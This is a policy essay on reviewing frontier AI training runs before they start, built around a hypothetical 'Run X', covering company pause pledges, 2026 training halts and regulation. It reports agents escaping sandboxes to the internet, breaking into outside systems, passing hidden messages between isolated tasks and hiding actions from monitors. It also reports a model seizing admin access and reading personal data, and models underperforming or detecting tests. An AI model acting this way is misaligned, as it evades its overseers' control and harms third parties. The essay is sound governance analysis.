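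The decision still leaves the nearly finished checkpoints from August and September in storage that hasn't reached SL4, just as the old plan would have left the May and June checkpoints. A stricter signer could reasonably have insisted on a fourth month of delay, which would protect most of the August and September checkpoints and cost about $60 million if the chips stayed 80% busy.

### What reopens the review

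The signers approved a particular run on particular evidence, so they have to review their decision if either changes. The company should decide in February what kinds of change require a new review.

Checkpoint results are the most obvious trigger for reopening the review. Under the scaling law used for the forecast, Run X's loss should be about 0.70 halfway through pretraining, on 31 July. The forecasters correct that figure with data from the trial runs and write it down, and the signers agree to reopen the review if the loss is 0.69 or below. The difference is less than 2%, but the company would expect a drop of that size from roughly 50% more compute. The Frontier Model Forum describes perplexity as a more continuous measure than ordinary tests and notes that developers can track it on text from a single field. Run X's engineers can track the loss on writing about software flaws separately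 and notice if the model is learning hacking faster than everything else.

In the RL phase, testers can measure task length directly. Suppose that by early November the model has already gained the two doublings that the forecasters expected by the end, and they expect another half doubling from the rest of the phase. If their uncertainty stays the same, the chance of crossing rises to 27%. SL4 would be in place by then, but the engineers may have built the sandboxes and monitors for a weaker model. Westover compares waiting until a model is dangerous to planning to brake at the edge of a cliff, with brakes that may work more slowly than the driver thinks. The triggers should therefore go off well before the threshold.

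A test result below the forecast shouldn't automatically loosen any requirements. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may deliberately underperform in a test, and Rodriguez reports that researchers testing OpenAI's Astra found it could tell around half the time that it was being tested.

The review should also reopen when somebody finds a weakness in the protections. In its safety case for a run in September 2026, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. On 20 September, during an exercise in finding obscure information offline, an agent got past the network restrictions and sent an outside chatbot 18 requests for help with the task. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for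 its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to test it.

The other runs had caused no problems, but they relied on the same network controls. OpenAI's guidelines, published eight days after the incident, call for a plan to pause all related runs as soon as a new problem might invalidate a safety case, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. A company can do this quickly only if it has a list of each assumption and the runs that depend on it. Events outside the company may also weaken a safety case. Campos and colleagues recommend watching for signs such as growing criminal use of language models, which for Run X would mean that the thieves are becoming more capable.

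Unanswered alerts should stop a run without anyone having to decide. Under the same guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. In the September incident, though, the automatic switch didn't work, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Run X's shutdown drill should therefore test the automatic switch with an alert that everyone on duty is told to ignore.

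At $2 per chip-hour, an automatic pause of the whole cluster costs $400,000 an hour. If Run X's monitors produce 500 alerts a day and staff miss 1% of them, the run stops five times a day. If each restart takes an hour, the company would lose a fifth of the phase. Losses like that will annoy people, and someone will propose a longer time limit for answering alerts. Hiring more people to answer them would cost far less than the $2 million a day lost to pauses, and engineers can also build the system to pause only the agents involved.

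Most pauses will end within an hour with an ordinary explanation. The Run X company reopens the review if nobody can explain a pause within a day, or if two pauses in a week have the same cause. The run then stays stopped until the training team has revised the case and all four signers have accepted it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, researchers should look for the cause of serious misbehaviour by experiment, for example by repeating the training with one part removed. This could take weeks. If the trouble began at a known point, the company may be able to correct the fault and resume from an earlier checkpoint.

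By August the company will have put more than $600 million of chip time into Run X, which will make the run harder to stop than it was in February. The signers should ask whether they would start it knowing what they know now.

### When approval becomes routine

A review can turn into paperwork without anyone intending it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* says that risk management can quickly become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. Managers at each level also prefer to pass on good news, so those at the top may hear only a small part of what they need to know.

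The clearest sign of an ineffective review process is that no review has ever changed a run. Under the invented error rates used earlier, and with one run in five flawed, at least one of four independent signers would object to 47% of runs, so ten approvals in a row would happen less than once in 500 tries. Even a single signer would approve ten in a row only about 11% of the time. However, teams that expect a tough review may fix their plans beforehand. The board can check for this by comparing the first draft of each plan with the approved one. If the plans didn't change between drafts either, the review probably has no effect.

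Late waivers are another warning sign. Suppose the outside team copies Run X's weights on 5 October, and on 7 October the company decides the attack was unrealistic and drops the condition. The company may be right about the attack, but it should have said so before the result. It should keep a list of waived conditions, with the date of each waiver and who asked for it. A cluster of waivers in the last week before a deadline means the schedule is overriding the conditions.

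It is harder to notice when a company counts an inconclusive test as a pass. Rodriguez says that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI may have had other evidence. But if a company makes the same decision after an inconclusive result as it would after a pass, the test didn't affect that decision.

thezvi worries that a company could game almost any risk report if it wanted to, and says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a Californian law alongside the policy it actually uses. A board member could look for the same thing in an approval review by asking the engineers who run the cluster what the safety case requires of them. If they haven't read it, the company wrote it for somebody else. Dissents that repeat the last one, forecasts that nobody compares with the results, and reviews held after the launch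 date is public are all similar warnings.

The board can also test the signers directly. Once a year, its auditors could slip a deliberate error into a practice case, such as a red team report about the wrong cluster, and see whether anyone objects. Under the invented figures, at least one of four independent signers should catch it 97% of the time. If nobody does, the board should re-examine the runs those signers have approved.

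## What companies have promised and done before starting runs

The Run X signers delayed their run partly because the company had written a rule in advance about when to prepare. Real companies have published rules about stopping training since 2023. Most of these rules take effect only after a test on an existing model, and the companies later loosened some of them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

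Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and set the protections for each level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to train bigger models ran ahead of its ability to protect them. Scaling means training larger models, so the promise covered starting runs as well as releasing models.

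Whether the promise took effect depended on tests for the next level's abilities. Anthropic would test every three months and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even mid-run. Run X uses about eight times the effective compute of the previous model, so under the fourfold rule the first test would come around 30 April, halfway through pretraining, when the company would already have valuable weights to guard.

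In October 2024 Anthropic made its rule about training more specific. If one of its models needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would not train another equally capable model until the security was ready. Engineers would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and stop training if it became as capable. This comes close to an approval review, but it lets the company start a run before knowing how capable the model will be.

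In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition will seldom be met.

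Anthropic's later statements were similar. Tech Trenches describes a June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in October, thezvi took the company's filing for its stock market listing to mean that it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would pace its development only if the whole industry did.

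There is a reasonable argument for this position. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and perhaps 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, because the rival would take the lead.

But the same numbers don't rule out a short delay. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70%. A delay might cut its chance of being first to 45% but, by improving its safety work, raise the chance that its own AI turns out well to 82%. The overall chance would then be

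0.45 × 82% + 0.55 × 60% ≈ 69.9%,

which is almost the same. (The new figures are invented, and the original ones are a commenter's guesses.) A delay that lost less ground than this, or improved safety more, would be worthwhile even if nobody else slowed down. The argument supports dropping a promise to stop indefinitely. It doesn't support refusing ever to delay alone, and in the autumn Anthropic did delay alone.

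### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set a higher risk limit for training than for release. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was Medium or below. A model that scored High could still "be developed further", but one that scored Critical could not. The rule couldn't stop a first run, because a model had no score until OpenAI had trained it.

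In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scores with the rule described earlier, which requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model. Under that rule, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. In August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework. The new version may well be stricter, but the rule was a weaker promise than its wording suggests, because OpenAI could rewrite it just as it started to matter.

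In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning score before its protections were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, it added that Google's use of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

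In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta would protect the model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that condition, a company with ordinary security could store such a model without extra protection.

| Policy | When the company has to stop | Could it stop a run before the start? |
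| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | its models outgrow its protections | yes, if a test on an earlier model shows the danger |
| Anthropic, 2026 | the same, if it also has a significant lead | seldom |
| OpenAI, 2023 | a model is Critical even after safeguards | no |
| OpenAI, 2025 | a model is Critical and lacks safeguards | no, but it could stop a later phase |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | a model reaches a warning score too early, unless other steps are enough | only if the company applies it to the next model |
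| Meta, 2025 | a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | no |

Under these policies, a forecast alone isn't enough to stop a run. Run X's company could approve the 1 March start at the February review and still comply with any of them, provided that its previous model had passed its tests.

OpenAI made a broader promise in a post on 30 November 2026, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking other developers to commit to the same. Tech Trenches pointed out that the post included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

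### OpenAI's hold in August

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs in which they could execute code. It then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

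Help Net Security attributed these steps to the break-in and to preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The evidence about Astra makes the hold look more like an approval review, because OpenAI acted before it was sure what the model could do. But OpenAI hasn't described any scheduled review that led to the hold. It reacted to an incident and a worrying test result.

OpenAI said it would use the hold to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". These aims are sensible but make a poor condition for ending a hold, because the announcement gave no test or score that would count as enough evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also increasing the computing power it used to study how its systems reason and act.

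OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it announced the hold on 18 August and lifted it on 28 August. Outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement whether the ten extra days had produced enough evidence or the company had become impatient.

Twenty-three days later, a configuration error let an agent in a training run reach the live internet. Either the August tests were too weak to find the error, or somebody introduced it afterwards, in which case passing the tests had stopped being good evidence within weeks. However, the monitoring that OpenAI had strengthened in August detected the escape quickly.

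### How the September pause ended

After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later.

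Before it restarted, OpenAI had done three things:

1. It had barred its research environments from the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.
2. It had set teams of AI agents to attack those environments, using its strongest models as the attackers, and had fixed the weaknesses that they found.
3. It had improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down.

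In the attack, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up services it ran itself. With these they broke out of their sandboxes, got from one system into another and connected to the internet. OpenAI had meant to keep some tasks isolated from one another, but the agents managed to pass messages between them. One flaw was in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so a company that had installed every official update would still have been exposed.

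It is less clear what result would have kept training paused. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the attack had turned up no way onto the internet that was both trivial to use and invisible to its monitors. There could still be an easy route that the monitors would notice, or a difficult one that they would miss. The easy route may be acceptable if staff can stop the model in time. The difficult one is a problem because OpenAI's models keep getting better at difficult attacks.

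OpenAI's guidelines, published three days earlier, call for safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues. The escape had disproved an assumption in the September run's safety case, so the resumed runs needed a revised case. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times mentions a revised case or names anyone who approved the restart.

Outside checking was also incomplete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

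### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also suspended certain pre-release security tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments after incidents in 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report, describes four models that reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

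The delay to pretraining was different, because Anthropic said no incident had caused it. Amodei announced it on 30 November in the essay that proposed new legislation. The company had recently decided that training its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore delayed pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

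A delay of exactly six weeks would move the start of the run into January only if it was originally due on 20 November or later. The longest possible delay is 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January. When Amodei published the essay, the original start date was that same day or had already passed.

The run could start later still. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone it further if the company was unhappy in January with how far its safety and security work had come, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

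Besides moving staff and building restricted clusters, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. It was also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude was helping to write. This is understandable after the flaw in Brotli, but software that an AI writes quickly could introduce new flaws. The 18,000 figure shows that people were working hard, but it is weak evidence of readiness because Amodei's summary doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

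The delay applied to the pretraining of one model, and other work continued. Amodei did not claim to have stopped research, smaller runs or later training of existing models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month when the delayed run should have begun. Anthropic did hold back the general release of some newer models until their misuse filters improved. All of this is consistent with the announcement, since Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

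The paragraph announcing the delay leaves out most of what the Run X signers would have wanted to know. Amodei didn't give the run's original date or planned size, the security level Anthropic had in the autumn, or the level it wants by January. He also didn't say who made the decision, or whether it came from a formal review with a written case and a dissent. Anthropic did reach the kind of decision an approval review is supposed to produce. It compared its protections with what the next model would need, found them inadequate and delayed the start, which is rare enough to matter. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has a procedure that would lead to the same decision next time, or whether this one depended on its chief executive being worried.

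| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | its largest planned RL run and some other RL training | training and other tool use with its most capable models | pretraining of its next model |
| What caused it | a break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | an agent's escape to the internet | a decision that protections weren't good enough |
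| Did a scheduled review cause it? | none described | no, an alert did | not disclosed |
| What would end it | more evidence of alignment | repairs, and new attacks on the environment | Anthropic being satisfied |
| Could outsiders check? | hardly | in part, from OpenAI's account of the repairs | hardly |

### Doubts about the delay

The delay may not have happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts, so the company's own documents are the only evidence for either date.

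One of those documents, Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October, is better evidence than the essay, which came five weeks later. In the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of its weights and intellectual property. The filing listed this among the risks to investors and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Even Tech Trenches believes something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

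The filing and the essay almost certainly describe the same delay, since the dates fit and both concern the next frontier model, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have said so. If it is the same delay, the essay added alignment as a reason and made the delay sound new. Some headlines about the filing wrongly said that Anthropic had halted training, when pretraining hadn't begun.

A second doubt is about publicity. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI. Amodei published the essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 all came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. There were so many of these events that year that almost any week would have been close to one. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post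 noted that the delay ends at about the time a new US Congress takes its seats, which would suit a company that is lobbying for legislation.

Publicity is also part of Anthropic's stated strategy. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safer practice, job candidates and customers notice, and rivals copy it. A secret delay couldn't have that effect, so announcing it is weak evidence of bad faith. thezvi objects that a leading company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. Anthropic has also announced its delay without publishing the standard behind it, so rivals don't know what to copy. Another company could announce its own six-week delay, do very little during it and claim to have matched Anthropic.

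The hardest doubt to answer is that Anthropic may have needed the gap for later training anyway. The replies under StanislavKrym's post are only partly convincing. One commenter thought somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. That would require an employee who knew the original schedule and was willing to take the risk, and the October dismissals at OpenAI won't have encouraged anyone. Another thought Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain unless it believed superintelligence was only months away. RogerDearnaley gave the best reply, pointing to the researchers Anthropic had moved to safety work. The company gave something up by moving them, whether or not the chips were busy.

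Even a convenient delay can make the run safer. If Anthropic's weights are better protected in January than they would have been in November, they will be harder to steal, whatever the company's motives were. The motive matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do next time, when a delay might hurt the company.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work counts. Tech Trenches found no mention in the CEO's essay of anyone checking the 14 days or logging the jobs that used the model.

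An outsider with enough access could settle much of this. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was about the pace of development, and METR's stay ended before the delayed run was due to start. A later evaluator could read the schedule from before the decision, check how the reserved chips were used in December, and compare November's security measures with January's. It could do this without seeing the model architectures that Anthropic doesn't want to share.

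## Notice to and approval by outside bodies

Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next pretraining run and will also decide when to start it. Neither decision requires a government's permission. The EU requires notice of a large training run, while California and New York require published safety plans. Several people have proposed stricter rules, the strictest of which would let governments stop a run before it begins.

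### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the company learns that it will.

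Run X would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold about 35 hours after the start, but its company can't wait until then to notify the Commission. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tell companies to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run begins, and to notify it if the estimate is over the threshold. Run X's company had already reserved the chips when it opened its review on 1 September 2026, so it could make the estimate then. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, the notice is due by 15 September under a strict reading, more than five months before the planned start.

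The guidelines accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. They also count compute used to generate training data, which a simple count of FLOP omits. Precision hardly matters for Run X, since even the lowest estimate of its compute is about 60 times the threshold.

The Commission has no procedure for approving a training run, and a company that has given notice doesn't have to wait for an answer. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may disagree, but training can continue in the meantime. The Commission can later evaluate the model, demand measures against a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model from the European market. The duties to reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft apply from the first day of training, because the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run.

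Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory has to write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give a copy to the Commission's AI Office. The framework includes an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Signatories also agree to run tests at set points during training and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is close to an approval review, but the company itself judges what is acceptable, and its detailed report on each model isn't due until release.

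California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other things, capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. They must review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 doesn't require notice of a training run or a review before it starts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policy, by trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving public bodies ways to check it.

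SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. They must register with the state too, so the state will know which companies build frontier models, but not when one of them is about to start a training run.

Two earlier American measures had more requirements for developers to meet before training. California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and send a copy to the state's attorney general. These duties resemble the Run X signers' conditions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because a law aimed only at the largest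 models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous.

The other measure was a federal one, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It told companies to report planned as well as current training of models above 10^26 FLOP, and how they protected the training and the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. Under that proposal, Run X would have appeared in the report for the third quarter of 2026. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

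| Measure | Status | What it asks for before training | Permission needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | in force | notice | no |
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary | a general plan, sent to the AI Office | no |
| California, SB 53 | in force | a general plan, published | no |
| New York, RAISE Act | from January 2027 | a general plan, published, and registration | no |
| California, SB 1047 | vetoed in 2024 | a plan for the particular model, with security and a shutdown ability in place | no |
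| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked in 2025 | notice | no |

Run X's company could therefore have started the run on 1 March, with its security upgrade three months late, without breaking any rule about starting a run, as long as it had sent its notice and published its plans. It might still have broken the EU's duty to protect the model adequately, but a regulator would have had to establish that during or after the run.

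### Telling governments more

The smallest step beyond current law would be a fuller notice. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, where appropriate, and to share details with trusted bodies if they couldn't publish them. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what companies could share before a run. A company would give the expected dates, the compute, the contents of the training data, the location and owner of the cluster, and its security measures. It would also forecast the model's abilities, say whether they approach a threshold, and name the teams that will test the model and how many weeks they will have.

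Belfield argues mainly that governments need time to prepare. National security agencies could help protect the cluster, and public testing institutes could keep staff free for the month when the model is due. After the run, anyone could compare the forecast with the result and the promised tests with those actually done. He thinks the extra work would be small because a company planning a frontier run already has this information. For Run X, that is true of everything except perhaps the forecast, which took the company months to produce.

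A notice like this would have exposed the problem with Run X. An official who saw an RL phase starting on 29 June and a security upgrade ending on 1 October could have asked about the gap in September. But the official could only have asked, because under Belfield's proposal the company shares information and doesn't seek approval.

### Licences and the power to block

Under a licensing system, a company may not start a training run until an authority approves it. Anderljung and colleagues raised licences as an option in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same year, OpenAI proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for efforts above a high threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for companies and open-source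 projects below the threshold.

Under a blocking power, unlike a licensing system, a run goes ahead unless the authority stops it. The difference matters when officials are busy. Suppose an authority is notified of 20 runs a year and has the staff to examine eight (invented figures). Under licensing, the other 12 would have to wait, however harmless they are, while under a blocking power they would start without outside review. Licences are safer if the authority is competent and well staffed, but an understaffed one would soon face pressure to approve applications without reading them.

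Amodei has moved towards supporting government powers to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated research risks. Anthropic then gave lawmakers a draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The bill would also require companies to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. A company could still train the model and use it internally, and a danger is rarely imminent when a training run starts.

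His November essay went further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles, which would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party it has authorised, tests and audits models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can stop its release, its internal use or its training under a clear procedure.
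3. Independent evaluators get access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the authorities can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of ability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

The first principle amounts to a legal duty to hold an approval review. The fifth resembles the rule that delayed Run X, but it applies to models that reach a certain level of ability. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* similarly describes a power over models that exceed thresholds. On 1 March, Run X's model would not have exceeded any threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a forecast is enough to trigger the power, and whether an 11% chance is high enough. If they required proof,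 the authorities could act only on a checkpoint, when the weights would already exist.

thezvi supported mandatory risk assessments but asked who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. Blocking powers partly answer his worry about companies gaming their reports, since a company that files an empty one risks losing months of training. They do so only if the authority has people who can recognise an empty report.

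Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. If such claims succeed, a company will want to be able to show a court a written safety case dated before the training run.

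Other American bills focus on finished models or go much further than Amodei. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would have independent evaluators check new models, and a bill in preparation that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. OpenAI reportedly backs both. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

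None of this is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled, but that Democratic leaders want an AI bill and their party takes over both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump opposes broad restrictions, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Shared limits on capability

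In November, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. OpenAI left open who would enforce its proposals and admitted that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested setting the thresholds partly by log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in Run X's forecast. OpenAI published his warning that models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects new abilities, will be harder to audit and better at noticing that they are being tested. He would make going beyond a limit depend on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

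Suppose the limit were 0.70. Run X should reach that figure halfway through pretraining and finish at about 0.68, so its company would have to hold the run on day 60 or plan a run half the size. The scaling curve is so flat that a 1% error in the measured loss is equivalent to about 20% of the compute, so the hold could come as early as day 49 or as late as day 73. A common limit would therefore need a common and very precise way of measuring loss.

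Companies don't have one yet, because they divide text into tokens differently. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested comparing bits per byte instead, as thezvi reported. The conversion is

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Two models could both score 0.76, one with tokens averaging four bytes and the other with tokens averaging three (invented figures). The first would need 0.27 bits per byte and the second 0.37, so the second would be much worse at predicting the text despite having the same score. The models also have to be tested on the same text, which neither has trained on. Microsoft showed that this is possible when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private test set. The model got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called that arrangement a special case, but a regulator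 could make it routine by keeping its own secret test set.

Other problems would remain even with a perfect measurement. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps as models approach it. If that minimum were 0.5, going from 0.75 to 0.70 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.60 to 0.55 would remove half. Limits at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability. Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from the RL phase, so a company held at the limit could keep making its model more capable. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

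Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, PYMNTS reported. That matters little here, since a limit has to track general ability, not whether particular answers are true. A more serious problem is that nobody can say which dangers arise at which score, so any first limit would be a guess. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's graph.

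### Pacing the whole industry

An authority could also limit the overall pace of AI development without reviewing individual training runs. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools for such pacing. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, with four options it called tentative.

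The simplest is a temporary pause. The government would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

A looser version would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish most of the code and results from that research, so if a company used it to improve its models, its rivals would get the improvements too. Companies could use the remaining 5% to make models more capable. If Run X's 200,000 chips were all its company had, 120 days of pretraining would take 2,400 days, or more than six years, on a 5% share. The company would have to plan a much smaller run, and no official would have to judge its safety case.

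The third option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the delayed schedule, Run X's model would finish its RL phase on 11 December 2027. Its company could start using it to develop the next model in September 2028, compared with February or March 2028 under Amodei's proposed 90-day wait. The public would probably get the model before the company could use it for this purpose under either wait, but months before instead of weeks under the nine-month one.

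The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, if a government could carry it out competently. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average of their estimates. The example limit is a 1% chance per month, for each company, of AI permanently taking control from humanity. With three companies, that adds up to about 40% after 17 months. The group concedes that this is enormously high, and it derives the figure from an example in which going at full speed carries a 75% risk.

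A risk limit comes closest to an approval review, because an assessor would have to ask what happens if the next run produces a more capable model than expected, and whether the company would act on warning signs. The limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer design, which a quota on computing power does not. But it depends on contested estimates, and companies would lobby the assessors. A government could also use it against a company it disliked, which would be harder with a quota that applies to everyone equally.

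### Whether an outsider can judge a forecast

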